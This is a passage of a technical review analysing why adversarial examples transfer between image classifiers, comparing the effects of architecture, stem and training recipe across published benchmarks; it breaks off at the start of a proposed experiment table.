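These results apply to ConvNeXts with ordinary training. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), attacks fooled an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L on only 10.4% to 17.6% of images.

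TA-Bench does not report how often adversarial examples generated on ConvNeXt-B fool Swin-B, or the reverse. For each source, it gives only an average of nine separate results. If Li and colleagues published those results, readers could compare transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin with transfer from each of them to ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

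## The training recipe

Pretraining may explain part of the difference between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B as targets. Comparing networks with the same architecture but different training shows how large such an effect can be.

### Two versions of the same ResNet

Benz and colleagues tested two versions each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The ordinary version was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The other, called "tagged" here, was trained first on about a billion images, with their hashtags as labels, and then on ImageNet-1K. The table gives I-FGSM transfer rates between the four networks, corrected for clean error.

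| Source | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: tagged ResNet-18 | Target: tagged ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 80.2 | 83.0 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | – | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Tagged ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 60.6 | – | 55.5 |
| Tagged ResNet-50 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 51.9 | – |

Before correction, the tagged ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 51.0% of images, although the two have the same architecture. The ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.6%. For this target, sharing the same training mattered much more than sharing the same depth.

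Not all the other targets fit this pattern. The tagged ResNet-50 was fooled most easily by adversarial examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same depth, rather than on the tagged ResNet-18, which has the same training. The tagged ResNet-50 was also the weakest source against both ordinary networks and the tagged ResNet-18, so part of the large gap arises because its examples transfer badly to every target.

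A fairer calculation uses each source and each target equally often. With 18-layer sources and 50-layer targets, pairs with the same training average 67.8% and pairs with different training 54.3%, a gain of 13.5 points. With the depths reversed, the gain is 9.0 points. The same calculation for depth gives gains of 13.2 and 7.7 points, so sharing the training helped about as much as sharing the depth. But 18-layer and 50-layer networks of the same kind differ much less in architecture than a ResNet and a Mixer do.

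Benz's group also attacked ViTs trained without the larger ImageNet-21K set. The transfer table omits them, but their white-box results help explain why ViTs are hard to fool. Without the extra pretraining, ViT-B's smallest successful perturbation shrank from 0.468 to 0.408, compared with 0.375 for Mixer-B. Mixer-B also lacks that pretraining and is about as accurate as this ViT-B, so matching the training data removes about two-thirds of ViT-B's advantage. For the large models, it removes about three-quarters.

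### Three recipes for one transformer

Li and colleagues treat ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B as one architecture. This is nearly right, although BEiT encodes position in its attention weights instead of adding a position code to each token. The models differ mainly in training. The standard ViT-B trains on labelled images from ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K. DeiT-B uses only ImageNet-1K and compensates for the smaller dataset with heavy augmentation. BEiT-B first learns to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images, and the usual public version then trains on both labelled sets.

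Without self-ensemble, the three models scored within 4 points of one another as sources for the stronger attack in TA-Bench, and DeiT-B came last. Self-ensemble moved it to first place, and did the same on the 15 additional targets. The table gives the scores on those additional targets, with lower scores being better for the attacker. It also includes Swin-B, whose training recipe is close to DeiT's.

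| Attack | ViT-B | BEiT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack | 42.13 | 42.27 | 48.85 | 48.68 |
| With SGM | 39.80 | 37.29 | 40.91 | 31.88 |
| With self-ensemble | 49.70 | 38.79 | 36.42 | Not tested |
| With attention-weight gradients blocked | 44.36 | 41.19 | 37.73 | 36.01 |

Among other changes, Wei's group proposed blocking the gradients that pass through the attention weights. This improved DeiT-B's score by 11.1 points and Swin-B's by 12.7, but BEiT-B's by only 1.1, and it made ViT-B's worse. DeiT-B therefore responded more like Swin-B, which shares most of its recipe, than like ViT-B, which shares its architecture. DeiT-B and Swin-B started with the most room to improve, but they also finished ahead of the other two. The pattern was similar at a budget of 16/255, where DeiT-B gained 16.1 points and Swin-B 17.4, compared with 2.8 for ViT-B and 4.9 for BEiT-B.

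DeiT-B's training recipe includes stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, and this may be one reason the model gains so much from self-ensemble. The final classifier is trained on features that have not passed through every block, and self-ensemble also applies it to such features. Training one ViT with stochastic depth and one without would test this directly.

Training also changes how easily these transformers are fooled. Against the ResNet-50 examples made with SGM, BEiT-B's accuracy was about 11 points lower than that of DeiT-B or ViT-B, a wider gap than that between Mixer-B and Swin-B. BEiT-B was also the easiest of the three to fool under all seven generator attacks. Its different position encoding could contribute, but seems unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

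### How augmentation and soft labels change the gradient

The gradient that an attacker follows depends on how the source divides probability among the wrong classes. Let fₖ be the network's raw score for class k and pₖ the probability it assigns to that class. For an image with label y, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σₖ pₖ (∇fₖ − ∇f_y).

Each term moves the image away from its own class and towards one wrong class. Terms for more probable wrong classes get more weight, so if a network assigns most of its remaining probability to a few similar classes, the attack moves the image mainly towards those.

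Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the wrong classes. A network that learns these targets well gives similar weight to every wrong class, so its gradient points away from the correct class but not towards any particular wrong class.

Mixup and CutMix also soften the labels. Mixup blends two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Cutout blanks out a region and leaves the label unchanged.

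In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how these methods affect a source model. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using three random seeds per setting. Their main targets were CNNs trained without these augmentations. The table averages the individual transfer rates over four targets for PGD at 8/255. "Mild" means mixing 10% of the images or smoothing the labels by 0.1, and "strong" means mixing 90% or smoothing by 0.5. For Cutout, the settings differ in the size of the blanked region.

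| Training of the source | CIFAR-10: mild | CIFAR-10: strong | ImageNette: mild | ImageNette: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 59.9 | 33.5 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| CutMix | 48.1 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| Label smoothing | 50.4 | 52.9 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Cutout | 80.3 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |

Without any of these methods, the rates were 81.1% on CIFAR-10 and 27.1% on ImageNette. Applying CutMix to a tenth of the images reduced both rates by more than a third.

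Zhang and colleagues explain the losses by gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the alignment term, cos θ, from the analysis by Demontis's group. Smoothness depends on the largest curvature of the loss around an image, and a smoother source's gradient changes less as the perturbation grows. Label smoothing made the sources smoother on both datasets but reduced gradient similarity so much that transfer still fell. Mixup and CutMix also reduced similarity sharply, while Cutout reduced it slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette, which fits the idea that changing the labels does more harm than changing the pixels.

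These results seem to predict that DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt will be very poor sources, since their recipes combine Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. But ConvNeXt-B is one of the four best sources in TA-Bench, and DeiT-B ties with ViT-B under plain I-FGSM. One difference is that many of TA-Bench's targets were trained with similar augmentation, which could bring their gradients closer to the source's. However, Zhang's group report that their conclusions also hold for targets trained in other ways. The small datasets and the ResNet sources may also matter, so the size of the effect on a ConvNeXt is unknown. The group suggest that ViTs may be poor sources partly because of their usual training, and not just because of weak attacks.

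In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the augmentations that gave the best accuracy on new images produced the worst sources. Overfitting therefore may not explain why Mixers are poor sources, and adding augmentation to their training could make them even worse in that role.

Soft labels may help when they carry real information about the classes. Wang and colleagues describe the Dark Surrogate Model, an attack that trains a source to imitate a pretrained teacher's predictions and applies CutMix to the images. The teacher's probabilities indicate which wrong classes resemble the right one, information that label smoothing discards. Another method in their review, Model Alignment, fine-tunes the source to bring its predictions closer to those of a separately trained network.

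Sharpness-aware minimization improves a source model without changing the data or the labels. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In Zhang's tests, it raised the average transfer rate from 81.1% to 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.1% to 52.1% on ImageNette. In comparisons between copies of the same architecture, it was also the only method that brought the source's gradients closer to those of networks trained with each of the other methods.

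### Adversarial training of the source

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly after the worst perturbation within some budget ε. Zhang and colleagues show why this makes the loss smoother. Near an image where the loss is at a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the worst increase within a distance ε is approximately

½ σ ε²,

where σ is the largest curvature. Training against that increase penalizes curvature, and a larger training budget does so more strongly.

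But robust training also reduces gradient similarity, because the network learns from images unlike those used to train its targets. In experiments by Zhang's group, smoothness improved quickly at first as the training budget rose and then levelled off, while similarity kept falling. Transfer rose for small training budgets and fell for large ones. Zhang's group uses this trade-off to explain why a slightly robust source can beat both an ordinary one and a very robust one.

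Li and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with copies that other groups had retrained for transfer attacks. One copy had mild adversarial training, and another had fine-tuning meant to push adversarial examples away from the distribution of natural images. The other two methods collect many sets of weights and use a different set at each attack step. The table gives their scores at 8/255.

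| Training of ResNet-50 | Plain I-FGSM | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, 15 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.79 | 35.70 | 52.38 |
| Mild adversarial training | 47.49 | 43.00 | 62.08 |
| Distribution-based fine-tuning | 48.55 | 51.10 | 68.80 |
| Weights collected at a high learning rate | 74.84 | 31.82 | 50.79 |
| Weights sampled from a Bayesian model | 63.40 | 27.09 | 47.13 |

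Under plain I-FGSM, mild adversarial training improved the score by 40 points, more than five times the gap between the best and worst of the ten off-the-shelf sources in TA-Bench. An attacker who used only this attack would gain far more from retraining a ResNet-50 this way than from switching to a ConvNeXt, a transformer or a Mixer.

With the stronger attack, the slightly robust network became a worse source than the ordinary one, probably because the attack's random noise, shifts and resizing already smooth the ordinary network's gradient. Slight robustness then adds less smoothing but still reduces gradient similarity. The two methods that use many sets of weights kept an advantage, so retraining can help even when the attack is strong.

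The perturbation budget also matters. At 16/255 with the stronger attack, the slightly robust ResNet-50 scored 9.67%, again ahead of the ordinary one at 15.30%. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on transfer in which the source's curvature is multiplied by ε²/2. Doubling the budget quadruples that term, so a smooth source should have more of an advantage. Their ImageNette measurements agree with this, as adversarial training raised average transfer by 5 points at 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and 38 at 16/255.

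Random resizing may also affect robust and ordinary sources differently. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines when resizing helps a transfer attack and when it hurts. Its robust sources cover ResNet-50s, ViT-Bs and several kinds of adversarial training, and it concludes that no single architecture or training procedure is responsible for the effect. If resizing weakens perturbations from robust sources, that would help explain the reversal in TA-Bench, since the stronger attack uses resizing.

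In 2025, *Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures on a larger scale. The source models were DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, and the targets were larger CNNs and a ViT-Base. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, and had a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy on 2,000 images after the attack.

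| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Attacks from robust sources succeeded more often against both groups, but the gain was only 6 points on ordinary targets, compared with 35 points on robust ones. These figures include clean errors, so the 13.16% overstates the attack's success on robust targets. Clean errors do not affect the 35-point gain, because both kinds of source were tested against the same targets.

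The balanced calculation from the ResNet comparison gives an average accuracy of 23.0% when source and target had the same kind of training and 37.3% when they had different kinds. Sharing the kind of training therefore made attacks about 14 points more effective.

The ordinary networks in this experiment used existing pretrained weights, while the group trained the robust ones itself, so the two versions may differ in more than adversarial training. The study also did not test transfer to or from a ConvNeXt, hybrid or Mixer.

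### Adversarially trained targets

An adversarially trained ConvNeXt or Swin is much harder to fool than an ordinary one. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* tested 20 attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, each using five source models together. Two of these models were adversarially trained, and one was an ordinary ConvNeXt-T. The table gives the error rates for I-FGSM, for an attack that transforms different regions of the image separately, and for the study's own attack, which uses 200 sets of weights from the five architectures.

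| Target | I-FGSM | Regional transformations | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-L | 36.3 | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 10.4 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary Swin-S | 8.8 | 42.9 | 28.5 |
| Robust Swin-B | 11.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 |

Transforming regions of the image raised the ordinary ConvNeXt-L's error by 55 points and the robust ConvNeXt-L's by less than one point. The robust networks' error barely depends on the attack, so much of it probably comes from images they misclassify even without an attack. This would explain why I-FGSM seems to fool the robust Swin-B slightly more often than the ordinary Swin-S.

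Against the robust ConvNeXt-L, 16 of the 20 attacks produced error rates between 10.4% and 12.5%, while the other four reached 16.4% to 17.6%. All four are designed to make better use of several source models, and two of the five sources were robust. These attacks may therefore have done better because they followed the robust sources more closely.

Li and colleagues got similar results when they attacked a robust ConvNeXt-B, a robust Swin-B and a robust ViT-B with a convolutional stem, this time at 8/255. Under the stronger attack, the three models' average accuracy was 94.79% with an ordinary ConvNeXt-B as the source, 94.80% with an ordinary Swin-B and 94.17% with an ordinary ResNet-50. Sharing an architecture with one of the targets gave no visible advantage. With the slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source, accuracy fell to 86.37%, even though this network was a worse source than the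 ordinary ResNet-50 against ordinary targets.

The source's training mattered more than its architecture against these robust networks. Scores for the ten ordinary sources differed by less than 3 points, while adversarial training changed ResNet-50's score by almost 8 points.

### Which networks share a recipe

Most networks in transfer benchmarks are trained in the ordinary way, but many of their recipes derive from the one Touvron's group developed for DeiT. Swin and ConvNeXt use most of that recipe. ResMLP, from the same group, also uses DeiT's settings except where its paper specifies otherwise. The table lists the main components of the published recipes for training on ImageNet-1K alone. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotation and colour shifts, and random erasing is similar to Cutout.

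| Network | Optimizer | RandAugment | Mixup | CutMix | Random erasing | Label smoothing | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | AdamW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swin | AdamW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConvNeXt | AdamW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ResMLP | LAMB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP-Mixer | Adam | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
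| Original ResNet | SGD with momentum | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The original Mixer is closer to this group than the original ResNet is. It lacks CutMix, random erasing and label smoothing, but it has the other three components. CutMix and label smoothing mix or soften the labels, which had the largest effects in the experiments by Zhang's group. Their absence from Mixer's recipe could help explain why perturbations from transformers tend to fool ResMLP more often than Mixer-B.

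Liu's group retrained ResNet-50 with nearly the same recipe as ConvNeXt, keeping the original architecture. Comparing how well adversarial examples from this model and from the original ResNet-50 transfer to ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT would directly measure the effect of the recipe. The closest existing measurements are SAT scores between retrained copies of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small ViT.

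## Which property best predicts transfer

The retrained ResNet-50s and ViT-Ss come from a 2024 ECCV paper by Hwang and colleagues, the broadest study of why some networks share adversarial examples and others don't. They measured the similarity of 69 ImageNet classifiers, ranked 13 architectural components by how well they predict that similarity, and compared the effects of changing the architecture and changing the training. The 13 components include the stem and several proxies for token mixing, but nothing about the training recipe.

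### How SAT scores a pair

Hwang and colleagues scored each pair of networks A and B with 50-step PGD at 8/255, on images that both classify correctly. Let r_AB be the transfer rate from A to B, and r_BA the rate from B to A. The score is

SAT(A, B) = log max{ s, 100 · (r_AB + r_BA) / 2 },

where log is the natural logarithm and s is a small constant that keeps the score finite when nothing transfers. The highest possible score is log 100, or about 4.61. The 69 networks form 2,346 pairs.

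SAT scores are fairly stable. For ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the two-way transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points across ten samples of 5,000 images. On a subset of eight networks, scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. In TA-Bench, the ranking of sources depended on the attack, but this is consistent with the high correlation because several of those sources were nearly tied, while SAT scores vary widely from pair to pair.

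Averaging the two directions loses information. A pair with 40% transfer one way and none the other way gets the same score as a pair with 20% both ways. When the group left out one direction, the simplified score had a correlation of 0.82 with the full one, though some of that agreement is automatic because the full score contains the simplified one. The loss matters most for networks that are easy to fool but produce attacks that transfer poorly, or the reverse. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that the directions can differ even within one family, in this case CNNs trained on medical images.

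### What the regression can rank

To find out which components matter, Hwang's group described each pair by 13 values, each recording whether the two networks differ in one component. They then fitted a gradient boosting regressor, which adds up many decision trees, to predict SAT from these values. It used 500 rounds, with trees up to 12 levels deep. They measured a component's importance by how much the predictions changed when its values were shuffled at random among the pairs.

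The base architecture label, such as CNN, transformer, MLP-Mixer or hybrid, best predicted transfer. The stem and input resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation functions and the presence of attention, while depthwise convolution hardly mattered.

The base-architecture label roughly follows the token mixer, so this result could reflect token mixing, or anything else that networks of one type have in common, including the training recipe. If transformers tend to share a recipe that older CNNs lack, the regression's estimate for base architecture will include the recipe's effect.

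The components are also strongly correlated. All 14 networks that cut the image into 4-pixel or 16-pixel patches use GELU, and 13 of them use layer normalization. Shuffling the stem values may therefore understate the stem's importance, because the activation and normalization columns still contain much of the same information. The same problem affects those two columns when they are shuffled.

Some of the labels are also inconsistent. The group's table lists PiT-S as a transformer and PiT-B as a hybrid, although they are two sizes of the same design. It lists gMLP-S and ConvMixer as hierarchical, although both keep a constant grid, and it gives the two ResMLPs opposite entries. These errors probably make hierarchy look less important than it is.

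Depthwise convolution ranks low as a predictor of transfer, but this is only weak evidence about ConvNeXt's mixer. The label applies to any network that contains depthwise convolution anywhere, so it groups ConvNeXt with EfficientNet and PiT, which use depthwise convolution very differently.

Only three of the 69 networks are labeled MLP-Mixers: gMLP-S, ResMLP-S24 and ResMLP-B24. The original Mixer is not included; its public versions fall below the group's 79% accuracy minimum.

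### The clusters as natural experiments

Hwang's group also used the SAT scores alone to sort the networks into ten clusters, a number it chose in advance. Its method, spectral clustering, treats the scores as the strengths of links between networks, summarizes each network's links in ten numbers, and groups networks whose summaries are close.

The first two clusters match the stem's patch size almost perfectly. Cluster 1 consists of the seven networks that the group lists with 16-pixel patches. Cluster 2 contains all seven networks with 4-pixel patches, plus ResMLP-B24, which has 8-pixel patches. Both clusters include networks that use attention and networks that combine tokens in other ways.

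The table compares networks that differ in relatively few respects. Each row is a small natural experiment, although none changes only one thing.

| Networks | Main differences | Main similarities | Same cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | Token mixer | 16-pixel patches, constant grid | Yes |
| Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T | Token mixer | 4-pixel patches, four stages, recipe | Yes |
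| ResMLP-S24, ResMLP-B24 | Patch size, network size | Token mixer, constant grid | No |
| DeiT-S, XCiT-M24 | Stem, type of attention | 16-pixel spacing, constant grid | No |
| ViT-S/16, ViT-B/32 | Patch size, network size | Token mixer, constant grid | No |
| BoTNet-26, GC-ResNeXt-50 | Spatial self-attention in BoTNet only | Stem, resolution | Yes |
| HaloNet-50, SE-HaloNet-33 | Stem, depth, channel attention | Local attention, resolution | No |

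The networks fall in the same cluster in all three rows where they share a stem, even though their mixers differ. They fall in different clusters in the other four rows, where the stem or patch size differs.

The training recipe could explain some of this. DeiT and ResMLP share both a recipe and a stem, as do Swin and ConvNeXt, so either feature explains those matches equally well. gMLP-S is better evidence for the stem, because the timm version has its own recipe label, "ra3".

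The recipe cannot easily explain why clusters 1 and 2 are separate, though. Swin and ConvNeXt borrow most of DeiT's recipe, yet they are not in its cluster. The two ResMLPs are stronger evidence, because they have the same mixer and come from the same research group, but only ResMLP-B24, which has finer patches, joins Swin and ConvNeXt. Its grid is constant while theirs shrink, which suggests that patch size matters more here than hierarchy. But ResMLP-B24 is also much larger than the other ResMLP, and it is the only network that separates patch size from hierarchy in this way.

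ResNet-50 also suggests that the training recipe isn't the only factor. The original model reached 76.1% accuracy, below the minimum for the 69 models, so the version included must have been trained better. It was still grouped with other ResNets rather than with ConvNeXt.

Clusters 4 and 5 provide a less obvious test. Their 12 networks are mostly ResNets in which attention replaces some convolutions. All 12 take 256-pixel images and start with three 3 × 3 convolutions. In the six networks of cluster 4, a pooling layer after these convolutions shrinks the grid, while in the six of cluster 5, the third convolution shrinks it. No other property in the group's table divides the 12 networks the same way. Each cluster includes BoTNet and HaloNet variants and at least one network without spatial self-attention. The table doesn't record training recipes, so the two clusters might also differ in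 how their networks were trained.

These clusters also fit the earlier predictions for hybrids. BoTNet and HaloNet group with convolutional networks, while CoaT, which adds convolutions to its attention layers, groups with Swin. Visformer is in cluster 3 with PiT and XCiT, and ConViT is in cluster 1 with DeiT.

ConvMixer is the main exception to the stem pattern. It has 7-pixel patches and a constant grid, but it falls in cluster 8 with convolutional networks such as ResNeSt-50. Its depthwise convolution may matter more than its patches here. However, no other network in the study has 7-pixel patches, so there was no close match for ConvMixer to be grouped with. PoolFormer is in the same cluster, but it is weaker evidence against the stem pattern because its first layer has overlapping windows.

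Two networks can also share a cluster because they transfer similarly with the other 67, even if transfer between the two is modest. This may partly explain why ConvNeXt-T groups with Swin-T here, while ConvNeXt-B resembled CNNs as a target in TA-Bench. The keywords that Hwang's group attached to the clusters can be inaccurate too. Those for cluster 1 include global average pooling before the classifier, but five of its seven networks use a classification token instead.

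### Retraining compared with redesigning

Comparing models' components doesn't show the effect of the training recipe, so Hwang's group measured it separately. They compared versions of ResNet-50, and versions of ViT-S, that differed in random seed, optimizer settings such as the learning rate, or the whole training regime. The table gives the average SAT scores, with the corresponding transfer rates in brackets. Because the scores are averages of logarithms, these rates are geometric means, which are somewhat lower than ordinary averages.

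| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimizer settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or about 15%.

The group concluded that architecture matters more than training, because 2.73 is lower than both 3.27 and 3.44. They also found that averaging the predictions of networks with different architectures improved accuracy more than averaging the predictions of networks with the same architecture trained in different ways.

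The same numbers can also be read another way. If we start with two ResNet-50s that differ only in seed, changing the training regime lowers the score by 0.96, and then moving to different architectures lowers it by another 0.54. On this reading, training accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total drop of 1.50. For ViT-S the two steps are almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.71.

Neither reading is decisive. The 69 networks do not share a training recipe, so the figure of 2.73 reflects differences in both architecture and training. Comparing it directly with 3.27 attributes some of the effect of training to architecture.

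The stepwise reading may err in the opposite direction and understate the effect of architecture. It assumes that training recipes vary as much among the 69 networks as among the retrained ResNet-50s, but they probably vary less. The 22 ResNet-50s include two trained on about a billion extra images, and the seven ViT-Ss include one trained to imitate another network (distillation) and three pretrained without labels. The group excluded networks with extra data or distillation from the 69. If the recipes of the 69 are more alike, training accounts for less than 0.96 of their drop and architecture for more than 0.54.

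The ResNet-50s may not all have the same architecture. Four come from the GluonCV library, including one called "v1c". The group's table lists the 101-layer "v1c" network with three small convolutions in its stem, where the standard ResNet-101 has a single 7 × 7 convolution. If the 50-layer version has the same change, part of the effect attributed to training comes from the stem.

Many of the 69 networks are closely related, such as the versions of ResNet-50 with three kinds of normalization or pooling. About one pair in ten lies within a single cluster. Comparing only clearly different architectures would give an average below 2.73.

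We have no measurement of transfer between different architectures trained with the same recipe. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the last 0.54 is due to architecture, or whether the effects of architecture and recipe are additive.

### A crossed design with adversarial training

*Defense That Attacks* provides the missing combination for an extreme difference in training, because it compares ordinary and adversarial training across several families. Three of the families, DenseNet, EfficientNet and ViT, appear as both sources and targets. The table shows the targets' remaining accuracy, averaged over these three families from the results for individual source-target pairs. Every target counts equally in each cell, so its errors on clean images do not distort the comparison.

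| | Same kind of training | Different kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 12.8 | 35.4 |
| Different family | 27.0 | 38.6 |

Lower accuracy means better transfer. Compared with models of the same family and the same kind of training, accuracy is 22.6 points higher when only the training differs and 14.2 points higher when only the family differs. When both differ, it is 25.8 points higher, much less than the sum of the two separate increases.

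A stepwise account can be misleading because the effect attributed to each factor depends on which one changes first. If training changes first, it accounts for 22.6 points and the architecture family for 3.2. If the family changes first, it accounts for 14.2 points and training for 11.6. The SAT comparison follows only the first order, changing the seed, then the training regime, then the architecture, so it may give training too much credit.

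Sharing a family helped transfer much less when the source and target were trained differently. When ordinary networks attacked ordinary targets, the targets had 18.9% accuracy on examples from the same family and 35.7% on examples from another family. When ordinary networks attacked adversarially trained targets, the figures were 46.0% and 49.9%.

These results do not show that training recipe predicts transfer better than architecture in general. Adversarial training changes a network far more than a recipe change like adding CutMix does. Within each kind of training, recipes also differed by architecture family, since the adversarially trained CNNs used SGD and the ViTs used Adam.

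### Similar representations

Another approach is to measure how similar two networks' internal features are. This similarity might predict transfer well whether it comes from the mixer, the stem or the training recipe.

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this relationship on 20 CNNs, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure similarity. CKA measures how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of images, does the same for a layer of the other network, and compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the images in the same way. They averaged CKA over layers and also tried a version that compares only layers at similar depths.

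CKA did not correlate consistently with transfer under any of four statistical measures. A correlation sometimes appeared for one source network but not for others, and it disappeared in the pair-by-pair results. Overall CKA may have varied too little to reveal much, since it ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

They then trained a decision tree to predict success rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For untargeted PGD and FGSM, its squared error was about 19% larger than that of always guessing the average. But 74% of its predictions for untargeted black-box attacks were within one percentage point of the actual rate, as were 96% of those for targeted black-box attacks.

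The tree's good results are hard to attribute to similarity, because it could instead have learned how easy each target is to fool. The number of layers identifies most of the networks, and pairs involving the same network could appear in both the training and test data. Klause and Bunzel found no pattern in the tree that explained its accuracy.

The success rates are also odd, because the attacks succeeded on about 87% of images on the networks they were made for, but most of them succeeded on 92% to 94% when transferred. One of these is the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose minimal perturbations would normally transfer badly, as those of a similar attack did in the ConvMixer study. Something other than transfer probably contributes to the 2025 figures for these attacks, which are the ones the tree predicted best.

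SAT averages the two directions of transfer, which can differ. RegNetX-32GF was the easiest of the 20 networks to fool under all 14 attacks, but the worst source under eight of them. A symmetric measure such as CKA cannot predict this difference.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless recommend using CKA to choose source models for security tests. They would include at least one source that resembles the target, with a CKA score of about 0.55 or more, and one that does not, with a score of about 0.35 or less. They cite the earlier study as evidence that CKA can estimate success rates, but this reading is more optimistic than the study's mixed results justify. Testing with varied sources is still sensible. Cox and Bunzel hope to replace CKA with a measure based on the architecture.

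Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report a somewhat more positive result in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. They projected the source's features into a few dimensions, projected the target's features into the same space, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. In a test with five CNNs, greater overlap was associated with more successful FGSM attacks, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The method needs no knowledge of the target's weights or training, but the study did not test it on a patch-based network.

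There is a mathematical reason to expect a loose connection. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a network that computes features φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Now take a second network with features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

so it gives the same answer to every image. Any perturbation of the pixels transfers perfectly, however different the features are. CKA would notice the difference, because it ignores rotations of the features but not uneven stretching. A low CKA score is therefore compatible with perfect transfer.

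Gupta and colleagues also trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Universal perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on other copies as on the source, but perturbations added to the features inside the network mostly failed to transfer. The copies evidently respond to images in similar ways while representing them differently, which agrees with the high SAT scores between seeds.

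Feature geometry can still matter when it shapes how the network responds to pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied attacks on networks that pack many features into too few dimensions. The features overlap, and the attacks exploit the overlaps. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. The relationship is clear, but the researchers controlled the features, which isn't possible in a ConvNeXt.

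*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made matched comparisons of architecture, training objective and data, and found that no single factor explained which representations networks share, but it did not measure transfer.

### Gradients and robustness as predictors

Gradient similarity, the alignment term in Demontis et al.'s analysis, is closer to what an attacker uses. It still predicts transfer imperfectly, because iterative attacks move away from the original image and the angle between the two models' gradients may change along the way.

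*FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six small CNNs and shows how far gradient similarity and transfer can diverge. Among CNNs of the same size, the average cosine between gradients was −0.08, yet half of the perturbations transferred under a fixed budget. The fly models had a higher cosine, 0.14, and 61% transfer. The CNN figures come from only six ordered pairs, so the comparison is little more than an illustration.

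Changing the budget also reversed the comparison. Under the fixed budget, transfer was more common among the fly models than among the CNNs. When each perturbation was only as large as needed to fool its source model, the rates were 15% for the fly models and 29% for the CNNs. A predictor fitted to one kind of budget may therefore fail on another. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue for a similar reason that a success rate means little without accounting for the size of the distortion.

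The source network's robustness might also predict transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under a direct AutoAttack, then picked one source at random from each tenth of the ranking. For nine attacks, the correlation between a source's robustness and its transfer to the other networks was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't establish a relationship, though a moderate one remains possible. The test also covers only defended networks, so it doesn't address the large difference between ordinary and slightly robust sources.

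None of these predictors replaces an experiment on the mixer, stem and recipe. Even a perfect measure of gradient similarity would not show which of the three makes the gradients similar.

### A factorial experiment

To separate the three properties, someone would have to train networks with every combination of mixer, stem and recipe. A workable design has three mixers, two stems and two recipes:

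| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
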